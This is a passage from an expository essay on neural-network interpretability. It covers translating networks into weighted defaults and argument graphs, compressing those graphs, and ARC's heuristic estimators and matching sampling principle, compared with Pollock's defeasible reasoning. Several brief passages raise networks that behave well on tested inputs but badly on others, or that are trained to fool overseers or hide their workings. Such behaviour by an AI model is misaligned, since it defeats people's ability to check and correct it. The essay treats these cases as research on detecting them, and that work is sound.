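A negative weight counts against the default. In their example, typical employees have a boss (100), are young (−50) and attend classes (−70). Bob has a boss, isn't young and attends no classes, so he scores 100. Tom attends classes, isn't young and has no boss, so he scores −70 and is the less typical employee. A unit adds up its weights in the same way. Its bias and the logistic function don't change the order of the results, so H's two defaults rank the four emails in the same order as H's activity does. *From Common Sense Reasoning to Neural Network Models through Multiple Preferences* (2021) reports a proof that an interpretation built from a network's activities satisfies the weighted defaults built from its weights.

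Each unit gives its own ranking of the examples. For questions about several concepts, such as whether typical employed students are young, Giordano and Theseider Dupré combine the rankings. One example is more typical overall than another if it is more typical for some concept and at least as typical for all the rest. Some examples are incomparable under this rule, so the combined order guarantees System P but not rational monotonicity.

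To check a typicality statement, we find the most typical examples and see whether they all have the property. "Typical spam comes from an unknown sender" is true of the filter, because an email that has a link and comes from an unknown sender activates the output most. But the answer depends on which inputs we include. If our collection contained only the other three kinds of email, the most typical spam would come from a *known* sender, and adding one email of the fourth kind would reverse this. We also learn little about the other inputs from a statement about the most typical ones, although every input counts towards an average.

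### The same filter as an argument graph

*From Weighted Conditionals of Multilayer Perceptrons to Gradual Argumentation and Back* (2021) points out that we can see the same network either as weighted defaults or as a weighted argument graph. Potyka (2020), in *Interpreting Neural Networks as Quantitative Argumentation Frameworks*, gives an exact translation into a bipolar graph. Each unit becomes an argument. A connection with a positive weight becomes a support, and one with a negative weight becomes an attack. The argument's base score is τ = φ(bias), and its strength is

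$$s_a = \varphi\Big(\ln\frac{\tau_a}{1-\tau_a} + \sum_b w_{ba}\,s_b\Big),$$

where $w_{ba}$ is the weight of the connection from b to a. The logarithm turns the base score back into the bias.

In the spam filter, H has a base score of φ(−1) ≈ 0.27 and "spam" has one of φ(−2) ≈ 0.12. "Link" supports H, "known sender" attacks H, and H supports "spam". For an email with a link from a known sender, the strengths are

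$$s_H = \varphi(-1+3-2) = 0.5, \qquad s_{\text{spam}} = \varphi(-2+4\times 0.5) = 0.5.$$

These match the table because the graph and the network do the same calculation. Potyka shows that this holds for any feed-forward network of this kind.

Researchers did learn something about argumentation from the translation. Potyka tested the formula, with all weights set to 1 or −1, against 14 properties that researchers want such formulas to have. One is that an attacker and a supporter of equal strength cancel out. The formula has all 14, except that a base score of exactly 0 or 1 can never change. DF-QuAD does less well. If an argument has an attacker and a supporter that both have strength 1, DF-QuAD leaves it at its base score no matter what other arguments attack or support it. *Deep Arguing* (2026) also uses Potyka's formula.

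Potyka expected argument graphs to be of little immediate help in understanding networks, because a large, dense network is just as hard to follow when written as a graph. The graph of a network with 30 inputs and five hidden layers of 100 units has more than 43,000 attacks and supports.

### Compressing the graph

In 2023 Hamed Ayoobi, Potyka and Francesca Toni introduced SpArX, which makes the graph smaller by merging units that behave alike on a dataset. In the basic version, a merged unit gets the average of the original units' biases and incoming weights, and the sum of their outgoing weights. SpArX groups the units in every layer by their activity in the original network. *ILLC* (Kim and Lee, 2025) instead compresses one layer at a time and recalculates the activities after each step, so that later layers can compensate for earlier errors.

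They compared the two methods on 569 breast tissue samples, each with 30 measurements and a label of benign or malignant. They compressed nine networks by 80% each. The networks had 5, 10 or 20 hidden layers, with 100, 200 or 500 units per layer. The output error adds up the squared differences between the original and compressed networks' outputs. The structural error adds up the squared differences between each unit's activity and that of the merged unit that replaces it.

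| Hidden layers × units | Output error, SpArX | Output error, layer by layer | Structural error, SpArX | Structural error, layer by layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 × 100 | 0.1811 | 0.1666 | 1.4727 | 1.3671 |
| 5 × 200 | 0.0071 | 0.0071 | 0.5021 | 0.4843 |
| 5 × 500 | 0.0014 | 0.0014 | 0.3335 | 0.3327 |
| 10 × 100 | 0.0337 | 0.0137 | 0.8394 | 0.7825 |
| 10 × 200 | 0.0013 | 0.0010 | 0.3122 | 0.2968 |
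| 10 × 500 | 0.0008 | 0.0008 | 0.1224 | 0.1110 |
| 20 × 100 | 0.0131 | 0.0104 | 0.4342 | 0.4084 |
| 20 × 200 | 0.0014 | 0.0009 | 0.3694 | 0.3607 |
| 20 × 500 | 0.0006 | 0.0005 | 0.2621 | 0.2604 |

Compressing layer by layer reduces the structural error in every network, but by less than 10%. Kim and Lee write that the output error also improves in every case, but it is unchanged in three. They also describe the fall from 0.0131 to 0.0104 as a 26% improvement, but it is a 21% reduction. When they compressed the networks to explain individual samples, their method had a slightly higher structural error than SpArX in two of the nine networks. All these results come from one small dataset.

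The compressed graphs are still not easy to read. If 80% compression leaves a fifth of the units, the smallest network still has 100 hidden arguments and about 2,200 attacks and supports. Kim and Lee measure how hard a graph is to understand by multiplying together the number of merged units in each hidden layer. With five hidden layers of 20 merged units each, this network scores 20⁵, or 3.2 million.

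A compressed graph can also have no error at all on a dataset and still misrepresent the network. Suppose that in some collection of emails, unknown senders always include a link and known senders never do. Another spam filter has two hidden units:

- A has a bias of −2 and a weight of 4 from "link", and it supports "spam" with weight 3.
- B has a bias of 2 and a weight of −4 from "known sender", and it attacks "spam" with weight −3.

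A and B have the same activity on every email in the collection, so we merge them, and their outgoing weights add up to 0. If the output has no bias, both versions give every email in the collection a score of 0.5, and both errors are zero. In the compressed graph, nothing affects whether an email counts as spam. But if a known sender includes a link, the original filter gives the email 0.91 and the compressed one still gives it 0.5. *Free Argumentative Exchanges for Explaining Image Classifiers* (2025) also measures faithfulness on a test set, and such a score can't detect differences that appear only on other kinds of input.

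### From single inputs to averages

Some of this work does help people understand particular outputs or units. *Deep Argumentative Explanations* (Albini, Lertvittayakumjorn and colleagues, 2020) explains individual outputs with arguments that follow the layers of the network, and reports that people found the explanations comprehensible. *Explaining Neural Networks with Reasons* (2025) treats single neurons as reasons of different strengths. In a network that reads handwritten digits, one neuron counts as a reason for "this is a 3" with a strength of 2.36.

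A network's average output is a different matter, because it also depends on how often each input occurs. Suppose that half of all emails contain a link and half come from known senders. For the first spam filter, the average output is

- 0.44 if links are equally common from known and unknown senders,
- 0.48 if all the links come from unknown senders, and
- 0.39 if they all come from known senders.

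The argument graph and the weighted defaults are the same in all three cases. We could add the frequencies, but the graph would still give the strengths for only one input at a time. Going through four kinds of email is easy, but 30 yes-or-no inputs have more than a billion combinations. To estimate the average without going through them all, we need a description of how the units' activities vary together across inputs, which neither translation provides.

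## Heuristic explanations of neural networks as revisable estimates

A description of how a network's activities vary together is useful only if we can estimate an average from it. In 2022, Christiano and colleagues called for a heuristic estimator that would do this.

### What the estimator has to do

A heuristic estimator is modelled on a proof verifier, a program that checks whether a supposed proof of a statement works. A verifier establishes nothing about a statement until someone supplies a valid proof. A heuristic estimator takes a mathematical expression and a set of arguments, and always returns a best guess at the expression's value, even if the set is empty. It doesn't look for arguments itself. It has to accept several because no single heuristic argument settles a question. If Alice gives a reason to raise an estimate and Bob gives a reason to lower it, the estimator has to combine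 the two.

*Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) gives a small example, which is to estimate the sum of the sixth decimal digits of √101, √102 and so on up to √120. With no arguments, each digit is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 9, so the estimate is 4.5 for each and 90 in total. Each argument is a calculation of one digit. The first digit is 5, which raises the estimate to 5 + 19 × 4.5 = 90.5. The second is 4, which brings it back to 90. After all twenty arguments, the estimate equals the exact sum, 78.

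The 2022 paper lists six properties that a good estimator should have:

| Property | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Constants | the estimate of a constant is that constant |
| Linearity | the estimate of aX + bY is a times the estimate of X plus b times the estimate of Y |
| Respect for proofs | given a proof that X is at least 0, the estimate of X is at least 0, whatever the other arguments are |
| Irrelevant arguments | an argument with no bearing on X doesn't change the estimate of X |
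| Repetition and order | repeating or rearranging the arguments changes nothing |
| Presumption of independence | if no argument gives a reason to think X and Y are related, the estimate of XY is the product of their estimates |

The requirements about irrelevant arguments and independence are informal, since nobody has defined when an argument is irrelevant or when it relates two quantities.

Simple estimators easily break these rules. Suppose an estimator returns the midpoint of the tightest proven bounds. Let A and B each be 0 or 1, with definitions so complicated that nobody can prove anything else about them. Exactly one of the products AB, A(1 − B), (1 − A)B and (1 − A)(1 − B) is 1, so the four add up to 1. But we can only prove that each product lies between 0 and 1, so the estimator gives each 1/2. These estimates add up to 2, which violates linearity. The presumption of independence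 would give each product 1/4.

Christiano and colleagues knew of no estimator with all six properties. They did not require each valid argument to improve the estimate, because a true fact can move an estimate in the wrong direction by chance.

### A circuit with a shared input

They suggested logic circuits as a simple place to start. A circuit takes inputs that are 0 or 1 and combines them with gates. An AND gate outputs 1 if both its inputs are 1, an OR gate outputs 1 if at least one is, and an XOR gate outputs 1 if exactly one is. The task is to estimate how often the circuit outputs 1 when each input is 0 or 1 with equal probability.

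The simplest method presumes independence at every gate. In their example, which has three inputs, this gives 30/64, but the true figure is 1/4. The following circuit has the same numbers:

| Gate | Estimate | True value |
|---|---|---|
| a = z₁ XOR z₃ | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| b = z₁ OR z₂ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| c = z₂ OR z₃ | 3/4 | 3/4 |
| d = a AND b | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| e = a AND c | 3/8 | 3/8 |
| output = d XOR e | 30/64 | 1/4 |

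Every estimate is right until the last gate. If d and e were independent, exactly one of them would be 1 with probability

$$\tfrac38 \times \tfrac58 + \tfrac58 \times \tfrac38 = \tfrac{30}{64} \approx 0.47.$$

But d and e share the input a, so they tend to be 1 together.

Suppose someone points this out. When a is 0, d and e are both 0 and so is the output. When a is 1, which happens half the time, the output is 1 if b and c differ. If we presume that b and c are independent, they differ with probability 2 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 3/8, so the new estimate is 3/16, or about 0.19. This is now too low. Someone else then notices that when a is 1, either z₁ or z₃ is 1, so b and c can't both be 0. Each is still 0 a quarter of the time, so they differ half the time, and the estimate becomes 1/4. Both revisions came from studying the circuit's wiring, not from running it on inputs.

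### Means, covariances and cumulants

Christiano and colleagues then studied circuits that add and multiply ordinary numbers. They assumed that the inputs are independent and normally distributed, with mean 0 and variance 1.

Mean propagation estimates the mean of each value in the circuit, in order. For a sum it adds the means, which gives the correct result if those means are correct. For a product it multiplies them, which presumes the factors are uncorrelated. For (z₁ + z₂)(1 + z₂), this gives 0 × 1 = 0, but the true mean is 1 because z₂ appears in both factors.

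Covariance propagation also estimates the covariance of each pair of values. The mean of a product is the product of the means plus the covariance, so this method gives the right answer of 1. The covariance of a product with a third value depends on how the two factors and the third value vary together, and the method presumes that these three follow a joint normal distribution.

A circuit with n values has about n² covariances. To save time, we can track only some of them and set the rest to 0. An argument is then a list of which covariances to track, and we can combine several people's arguments by pooling their lists.

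Cumulant propagation extends the method to relationships among three or more values, and again sets everything it doesn't track to 0. It has all the desired properties except respect for proofs, since it can give a negative estimate for a square. We saw this with (X − 2Y + Z)², whose estimated average was −1.2 when we set the unknown covariance of X and Z to 0.

We can avoid the problem for covariances by tracking every pair, but the same problem arises at higher orders, where Christiano and colleagues knew of no remedy that didn't take exponentially longer. For example, if X has mean 0, X² has mean 1 and X⁴ has mean 100, then X⁶ must have a mean of at least 10,000. But if the third and fifth cumulants are 0 and we set the unknown sixth cumulant to 0 as well, we estimate that mean as 1,470.

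They also considered replacing each impossible estimate with 0. For (X − 2Y + Z)², this would assume that the unknown covariance exactly cancels the negative total from the known terms. There is no reason to believe it does. A simple version also violates linearity.

### Errors that the estimator can't predict

The 2024 paper looked for another requirement that might help identify a good estimator. Its guiding idea was that an estimator shouldn't be able to predict its own errors. For example, someone who expects to raise an estimate tomorrow, whatever they learn in the meantime, should raise it now.

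One version of this is called iterated estimation. Let G(Y | Π) be the estimate of Y given a set of arguments Π, and let Π′ be a smaller set contained in Π. Then

$$G\big(G(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi'\big) = G(Y \mid \Pi').$$

In the square root example, the estimate is 90 before the estimator sees the first digit, and the estimator should expect it to be 90 on average afterward.

A second requirement, error orthogonality, is that an estimator's errors on one quantity should not be correlated with its estimates of other quantities. Suppose an estimator tends to underestimate a network's output when its estimate of a certain neuron's activity is high. We could then improve its estimate of the output by adding some multiple of its estimate of the neuron's activity, so the estimator has failed to use information it already had.

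Both requirements are hard to check because they involve the estimator's estimates of its own output. A program could also satisfy iterated estimation by special-casing expressions that contain its own estimates and returning the answer the rule requires.

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues therefore tried a property that they could check from outside, which they called accuracy. They choose a distribution of expressions Y and some other quantity X that might predict the errors. An estimator f is accurate with respect to X if its errors are uncorrelated with X in the following sense:

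$$E\big[(Y - f(Y))\,X\big] = 0.$$

If X is always 1, this only requires the errors to average zero. That is a weak condition, since an estimator that always returned 90 could satisfy it over a large collection of digit sums like the one above. The property becomes harder to satisfy as we add predictors.

An accurate estimator can also be hard to compute. One of their two test problems was to estimate the average product of several variables with a joint normal distribution. They proved that even for a small set of simple predictors, finding an accurate linear estimator is #P-hard, or at least as hard as counting the solutions to a logic puzzle. They conjectured that finding any accurate estimator for this problem is intractable. Approximate accuracy is easier under some assumptions about the predictors, but they left the general case open. Accuracy therefore didn't provide a practical test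 for a general estimator.

### The matching sampling principle

In 2025 ARC adopted the more concrete goal of estimating a network's average output at least as well as random sampling does. ARC's *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains that ARC previously had no benchmark for deciding whether a method was good enough.

Heuristic explanations have difficulty outperforming sampling on ordinary averages, but sampling is a poor way to estimate the probability of rare events. Suppose a network causes a catastrophe exactly when three independent conditions all hold, each with a probability of one in a million. The probability of a catastrophe is 10⁻¹⁸, and we would need about 10¹⁸ samples to estimate it directly. If we know that the conditions are independent, we can instead estimate their probabilities separately, using about three million samples in total, and multiply them.

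ARC's conjecture, the matching sampling principle, starts from a network architecture, meaning the arrangement of units without their weights. In its first version, it states that every architecture has an estimator, and that for any weights there is an explanation no longer than some fixed multiple of their length. Given the explanation and any tolerance ε, the estimator

- takes at most a fixed multiple of the time needed to run the network on 1/ε² inputs,
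- has a squared error of at most ε² times the variance of the network's output, and
- is mechanistic.

The error limit equals the error expected from averaging 1/ε² random samples. For ε = 0.01, the estimator can run for about as long as it takes to run the network on 10,000 inputs, and its error can be at most 1% of the output's standard deviation.

This version has a loophole, because the explanation could simply state the answer. ARC closes it by splitting the input into a context c and a remainder x. The estimator now has to estimate the average over x for a context drawn at random, using an explanation that doesn't depend on the context. Its average squared error over contexts must satisfy

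$$E_c\Big[\big(G(\theta,\pi,c,\varepsilon) - E_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big)^2\Big] \le \varepsilon^2\, E_c\big[\mathrm{Var}_x[M_\theta(c,x)]\big],$$

where M is the network, θ its weights and π the explanation. With a long enough context, there are far too many possible answers for a short explanation to list.

The explanation doesn't have to make sense to people. ARC expects it to be in a formal language, and it may be as large and incomprehensible as the network. It should describe structure, while the estimator handles whatever is due to chance. Suppose a circuit with 100 input bits outputs 1 on 49% of inputs, when a simple heuristic argument gives an estimate of 50%. One possible reason is that some gates share inputs, as in the three-input circuit above, and the explanation can include this. Another is that only the first ten bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 for 49% of their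 1,024 combinations. In that case, the explanation is just that only ten bits matter, and the estimator checks the combinations itself. If it has time to check only 512 of them, it counts the others as half 0 and half 1. Its error is then only a little smaller than that of 512 random samples, which is why the principle is stated in terms of matching sampling rather than beating it.

An explanation is of little use if nobody can find it, so a second version of the principle requires a program that finds it in at most a fixed multiple of the training time. ARC imagines this program running alongside training and recording the network's structure as it forms.

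### What "mechanistic" rules out

A mechanistic estimator must never assume that the cases it hasn't examined resemble the ones it has. Suppose a network takes n-bit inputs, and the only explanation available suggests that its average output is 0. The estimator then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone who treated these as a random sample would estimate the average at 1. The mechanistic estimate is

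$$\frac{100}{2^n},$$

because 100 inputs have an output of 1 and nothing in the explanation connects them to the others. For 20-bit inputs, this is about 0.0001. If the network really does output 1 on every input, ARC believes that a short explanation of this exists, but the estimator can't answer 1 until someone supplies it.

The rule applies inside the network too. If two neurons are correlated on 100 samples, the estimator can't assume that they are correlated in general. It can use randomness to choose what to examine, as long as it doesn't generalise from the result. Replacing the random inputs with a fixed list that only looks random doesn't make sampling mechanistic, because we would still be generalising from the listed inputs to the rest.

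In the 100-input example, following the rule gives a much worse estimate than breaking it. ARC accepts this because a network could behave well on every input anyone tests and badly on others. It also hopes that if an estimator can match sampling on every network without generalising, then on trained networks, which have a lot of structure to exploit, it will do much better than sampling.

### Results on random networks

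ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, from May 2026, reports an algorithm that beats sampling on one kind of multilayer perceptron (MLP), a feed-forward network in which each unit receives a connection from every unit in the previous layer. The MLPs in the paper use the ReLU activation function, which replaces negative numbers with 0. Their weights and inputs are random numbers from a normal distribution, as weights would be before training.

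We can calculate the averages exactly in the first layer. Suppose a unit has weights of 3 and 4 on two independent standard normal inputs. Their weighted sum is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 5, so its average after ReLU is 5/√(2π), or about 1.99. The next layer is harder because its inputs are correlated and no longer normally distributed. ARC's algorithm is a form of cumulant propagation, which starts from a normal approximation and tracks the main departures from it.

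Let n be the width, the number of units per layer. Running one input takes about n² operations, so sampling takes time proportional to n²/ε². ARC's best algorithm reaches the same order of squared error in time proportional to n/ε², a factor of n faster. This holds for a fixed number of layers and a large enough width, under a condition on how ε shrinks as the width grows. Because the result doesn't guarantee a speedup at any particular width, ARC also tested networks with four hidden layers of 256 units. Its best algorithms beat sampling across amounts of computation spanning seven orders of magnitude. In some cases, they reached the same mean squared error as sampling with less than a hundredth as many arithmetic operations.

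The advantage was greater for rare events. With about the same computation as drawing N samples, the algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities of 1/(100N) with a relative error under 30%. If N is 10,000, such an event has a probability of one in a million, and there is only about a 1% chance that it appears in any of the samples.

The algorithm compares well with sampling on the number of arithmetic operations, but it often takes longer to run, and ARC made no serious attempt to optimise it for real hardware. Its running time also grows faster than sampling's as layers are added, and ARC hasn't matched sampling for networks whose depth grows in proportion to their width.

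A bigger limitation is that these networks are random. In a random wide network, the relationships among many units are mostly weak, so tracking the simplest ones is enough. Training can make particular complicated relationships important, and the algorithm has no method for identifying which ones to track. In the simplest trained case ARC has described, the network has one very wide hidden layer and only its output weights are trained. In 2025, ARC reported substantial progress on this case but no full solution.

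### Where the programme stands

*A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, a personal overview by one of ARC's researchers, states that ARC has no clear definition of "mechanistic". The usual substitute is a rule that a mechanistic estimator may not assume that unseen cases resemble seen ones. This rule works well enough for judging particular algorithms, but proving a theorem about all mechanistic estimators would require a definition.

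ARC also has no fully understood, non-trivial example of an estimator using structure that someone has supplied as advice. The overview calls continued failure to find one "a huge red flag". I think this gap matters more than the missing definition, because the method would rely on such advice to handle trained networks.

ARC's best guess is that the advice should be a kind of compression. A long random string has no short description that reproduces it, but calling it random captures everything important about it. Similarly, the advice might describe a structured distribution, and the trained weights would look like a typical random sample from it. The estimator could then treat a trained network much as it treats a random one. ARC doubts that this works exactly as stated, since a network might begin by scrambling its own weights with a function that is hard to reverse.

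Deliberate scrambling is a more general obstacle. Most cryptographers believe that someone could rewrite any program so that no efficient analysis of the code reveals more than its inputs and outputs do. If a network's weights hid its workings this way, no efficient study of the finished weights would reveal them. ARC therefore plans to watch training and record new structure before anything can hide it.

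Real inputs raise a different problem, because we can't deduce from a chatbot's weights how often people ask it for help with homework. ARC is willing to learn such facts from samples, on the grounds that training may have shaped the network to fool us but nothing has shaped the world's data to do so. It has done little concrete work on this and largely set aside anomaly detection while it works on average behaviour.

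Paul Christiano returned to ARC as its executive director in August 2026. His *Returning to ARC* describes the programme as two bets, the first of which is that every computational phenomenon has a good explanation. An example from mathematics offers some support. In 1853 Chebyshev noticed that slightly more primes leave a remainder of 3 than of 1 when divided by 4, and mathematicians eventually found a heuristic reason. Primes and their powers together should be evenly split, but the squares of odd primes all leave a remainder of 1, so the primes themselves should leave a remainder of 3 slightly more often. Christiano thinks this bet is very likely to succeed. It is hard to refute, however, because we can always blame a failed estimate on undiscovered structure.

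The second bet is that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour isn't much harder than training the network. Christiano thinks this is less than 50% likely to be true. He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before broadly superhuman AI makes its researchers' work obsolete. Those goals are to find explanations automatically and efficiently for networks trained on real-world data, and to use the explanations to answer questions that can't be answered by sampling. He thinks that if the approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within six to twelve months.

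## Which classical ideas fit heuristic explanations

Christiano and colleagues call heuristic arguments defeasible, but they cite no work on nonmonotonic logic. They compare their arguments with formal proofs, with random models of the prime numbers, and with algorithms that assign probabilities to unproved mathematical statements. Any comparison with Pollock, Dung, Adams or default logic is therefore an inference from the two bodies of work, neither of which makes the comparison itself.

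### New arguments, not new facts

SHA-256 is a hash function, a fixed public procedure that scrambles its input into 256 output bits. Nobody knows whether any 256-bit input produces 256 zeros. If we presume that the inputs to each operation are independent, each output bit is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the output bits are also independent, a given input produces all zeros with probability 2⁻²⁵⁶. There are 2²⁵⁶ inputs, so the chance that at least one input produces all zeros is 1 − 1/e, or about 63%.

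Anyone who makes this estimate already has the complete definition of SHA-256, which determines the answer, so only a new argument can change the estimate. For example, if someone showed that two of the output bits always agree, the estimate would rise to about 86%. The same is true of a trained network, because its weights are fixed and we can read all of them.

Pollock's account of what a person is justified in believing at a given point fits heuristic explanations well, because it depends on the arguments the person has built by then. Default logic and AGM don't fit. Their belief sets contain every consequence of the definition from the start, so the figure of 63% would never appear in them.

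Christiano and colleagues draw a related contrast with algorithms for logical uncertainty, which mostly learn from experience. After a pattern holds for 1, 2, 3 and so on, these algorithms assign a higher probability to it holding for the next number. The heuristic argument alone wouldn't raise such an algorithm's probability for the twin prime conjecture. The algorithm would give weight to arguments of that kind only after they had led to good predictions.

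### Removing a step and supplying a number

The presumption of independence gives a probability of 1/ln² N that x and x + 1 are both prime, or about 5,200 such pairs up to a million. Noticing that one of the two numbers must be even undercuts the step in which we multiplied the probabilities, but doesn't cast doubt on our estimate of how common primes are. It also gives us a new value, because if x is an odd prime, x + 1 is prime with probability 0.

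The red light in Pollock's example does only the first of these two things, so we return to whatever we believed before we looked. A heuristic estimator has no earlier position to return to, because the presumption of independence is already its default when it has no information about how two quantities are related. A warning that they might be correlated, without any indication of the direction, should therefore leave the estimate unchanged.

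Christiano and colleagues want the estimator to revise a good estimate only if an argument both undermines an independence assumption and suggests a different estimate. Jenner (2022), in *ARC paper*, similarly says that pointing out an ignored correlation overturns the old argument and should lead to a more sophisticated one, which may have a different conclusion.

The closest match in Pollock's theory is subproperty defeat. In the train example, the rate for trains in snow replaces the rate for trains in general, much as the rate for even numbers above 2 replaces the rate for numbers in general. Pollock argued that every intuitive example of specificity in the literature came from a requirement to use all the available evidence in some particular kind of inference, such as inference from frequencies. But he classed each argument as defeated or undefeated before asking how strong it was.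 For primes two apart, the known corrections only multiply the first estimate by about 1.32, so it would be odd to call that estimate defeated.

Christiano and colleagues also use "prima facie" much as Pollock does. They suggest that if someone proves that a convincing argument for a claim exists, without producing the argument, an estimator could treat this as a prima facie reason to believe the claim. A proof system can't rely on its own proofs in this way. Martin Löb showed in 1955 that if a system proves "if this claim is provable in the system, it is true", it can already prove the claim. An estimator might avoid the problem because it could move from the argument's existence to the claim without giving a high probability to the corresponding "if" sentence. Default logic likewise keeps its rules separate from "if" sentences.

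### Merging two arguments

A Hamiltonian cycle is a route through a network that visits every point once and returns to the start. Each link has a weight, and a cycle's weight is the product of its links' weights. Christiano and colleagues consider how to estimate the total weight of all the cycles, which is extremely hard to calculate even approximately. If every point in a network of n points has a link to every other, there are (n − 1)! cycles, so we can estimate the total by multiplying that number by an estimate of the average weight.

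Suppose a trader is planning a round trip through 11 towns. Any leg out of town A doubles her money and any leg into town B triples it, so the leg from A to B multiplies it by six. The other legs leave it unchanged. Every round trip leaves A once and enters B once, so it always multiplies her money by six. Suppose we haven't noticed this and try to estimate the average growth from how much each leg multiplies her money.

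We can start with the average weight of all 110 legs, about 1.29. If we presume that the weights of 11 legs are unrelated to whether they form a round trip, we get 1.29¹¹, or about 16.6. Someone then points out that a round trip leaves each town exactly once, so we should instead multiply the average weights of the legs *out of* each town. Someone else points out that it also enters each town exactly once, so we should multiply the averages for the legs *into* each town.

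| Estimate | Growth in the trader's money |
|---|---|
| S₀, from the average of all legs | 16.6 |
| S_out, from the legs out of each town | 12.4 |
| S_in, from the legs into each town | 7.8 |
| both arguments merged | 5.8 |
| true value | 6 |

To merge the two arguments, we presume independence once more. Imagine picking 11 legs at random, with heavier legs more likely. We treat "there is one leg out of each town" and "there is one leg into each town" as independent events, which leads to

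$$S_{\text{in+out}} = \frac{S_{\text{in}} \times S_{\text{out}}}{S_0}.$$

In an attack graph, the two arguments would attack each other, since one concludes 12.4 and the other 7.8. The grounded set would contain neither. The two preferred sets would both support the floating conclusion that the average is above 7, which is false. The weakest-link rule doesn't help either, because it measures how strong each argument is, and the best estimate here isn't the conclusion of either one.

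A better match is the formula that Pollock gave for overlapping reference classes, which we used to estimate whether Ana owns a car. It takes the same form if we write each rate as odds, meaning the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false:

$$\text{odds for the overlap} = \frac{\text{odds for the first class} \times \text{odds for the second class}}{\text{odds for the whole population}}.$$

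If 10% of Ana's town owns a car, this gives odds of (7/3 × 1/4) ÷ 1/9 = 5.25, or a probability of 84%. Both formulas can give an answer outside the range between the two figures we combine.

The merged estimate is defeasible too. Christiano and colleagues found that it works better than either separate estimate for many kinds of network, but can be much worse than even S₀ when a few links are far heavier than the rest. A random selection then often includes the same heavy link twice and fails both conditions at once, so the two events are correlated. They corrected for this by presuming independence only among selections without repeats.

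In the trader's case, both arguments lower the first estimate, and together they lower it further than either does alone. Pollock denied that separate reasons for a conclusion add up, but by 2001 he had accepted that defeaters sometimes can. In what he called collaborative defeat, several defeaters that are each too weak to defeat an argument defeat it together.

### A thousand presumptions

Suppose an explanation presumes independence 1,000 times, and each presumption has a 0.999 chance of being sound. How likely are they all to be sound? The answer depends on how the failures are related:

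| Assumption about failures | Chance that all 1,000 presumptions are sound |
|---|---|
| no two ever happen together (the worst case, as in Adams's bound) | 0 |
| they are independent | 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.37 |
| they all happen together or not at all | 0.999 |

The last figure is also the strength that the weakest-link rule would give the whole argument. As a probability, that strength is right only if a single hidden flaw would ruin every presumption at once. Someone who accepts each default outright believes that all 1,000 presumptions are sound, and Pollock's answer to the preface paradox would lead to the same belief. If the failures are independent, that belief is probably wrong.

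A heuristic estimate can be useful even if some of its presumptions fail, as long as the failures don't change the result much. Suppose a network's output is the sum of 1,000 products, and we estimate the average of each product as 1. If one pair of factors is correlated and their product averages 1.5, the average total is 1,000.5 instead of 1,000. But some failures change the result far more. In the neighbouring primes example, accounting for one overlooked fact reduced the estimate from about 5,200 pairs to one.

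The 0.999 also has to come from outside the argument, perhaps from how often similar presumptions have failed, because the probabilities inside the argument measure only chance.

### Valid arguments that make an estimate worse

Let A, B and C each be 1 or −1. If we know nothing else about them, we estimate A + B + C as 0. Someone then proves that A is 1, so we raise the estimate to 1. But if B and C are both −1, the true sum is −1, and a valid proof has increased our error from 1 to 2.

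Christiano and colleagues contrast this with valid proofs, which always bring us closer to the truth. In Pollock's theory, too, new information can lead us away from the truth. If the vase really is red, hearing Ann say that the light is red makes us give up a true belief, which we recover only when Ben tells us that she talks at random.

The proof about A still helps on average. If B and C are equally likely to be 1 or −1, the error shrinks in three cases out of four, and the average squared error falls from 3 to 2. This assumes that nobody selected the proof about A for being misleading.

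### Cherry-picked arguments

Suppose we want to estimate the sum of 100 numbers, of which 55 are 1 and 45 are −1. The sum is 10, but before we calculate any of the numbers, our estimate is 0. If someone shows us only the 45 calculations that come out as −1, our estimate falls to −45, even though every calculation is correct.

Generalising would give an even worse estimate. If every number we had seen was −1, we might expect the other 55 to be −1 too and estimate the sum as −100. Christiano and colleagues point out that how far we should generalise from examples depends on how they were chosen, whereas each calculated number contributes the same amount to the sum however it was chosen. A mechanistic estimator never generalises, which limits the error from cherry-picking but doesn't eliminate it.

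With infinite sums, there may be no end to the damage. Consider

$$X = \sum_{x=1}^{\infty} \frac{f(x)}{x^{2/3}},$$

where each f(x) is 1 or −1 with no apparent pattern. If the signs behave like coin flips, X is almost certainly finite, because the positive and negative terms largely cancel out. But the positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms alone to minus infinity. However many terms we have already seen, someone can therefore choose more that push our estimate as high or as low as they like. Pollock's idea of warrant depends on where complete reasoning would end up, but here there may be no final estimate.

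Christiano and colleagues show that two obvious remedies fail:

- **Debate.** Suppose that 100 numbers are 2 and 200 are −1, so they add up to 0. One debater argues for a high total and another for a low one, and they take turns revealing a number. After 100 turns each, they have revealed 100 twos and 100 minus ones, and the estimate is 100. In an infinite version of this example, the estimate rises forever.
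- **Proven limits.** They describe a quantity that provably lies between −1 and 1. Well-chosen arguments can still move its estimate from nearly −1 to nearly 1 and back again, without end.

Choosing a reference class can mislead people in a similar way. Someone who wants us to think Ana owns a car can mention that 70% of nurses do and omit that only 20% of people in the town centre do. Both figures are true, and our estimate depends on which we hear. Specificity settles some disputes about reference classes, because figures for a narrower class replace those for a broader one. But no term in a sum replaces another, so we may need to see a large share of the terms before the estimate is reliable.

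The natural defence against biased selection of arguments is to consider who chose them and why. If the best argument that a biased advocate can find for a high value is weak, that is evidence for a lower value. An estimator can't use this reasoning if it makes no assumptions about how people selected its arguments. Pollock's theory can represent the advocate's bias as an undercutting defeater, which attacks the inference from the examples we have seen to those we haven't. A mechanistic estimator never makes that inference, so the defeater doesn't apply to it.

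Christiano and colleagues have found these failures only in what they call "poorly behaved" quantities. They write that finding them in ordinary quantities would call their whole project into question.

### Do logic and statistics belong in one formalism?

A mathematician who spent about three months at ARC came to think that a combined theory was impossible, because presuming independence belongs to statistics and following a chain of deductions belongs to logic. On this view, the twin prime argument's use of both is not evidence that a single formalism underlies them.

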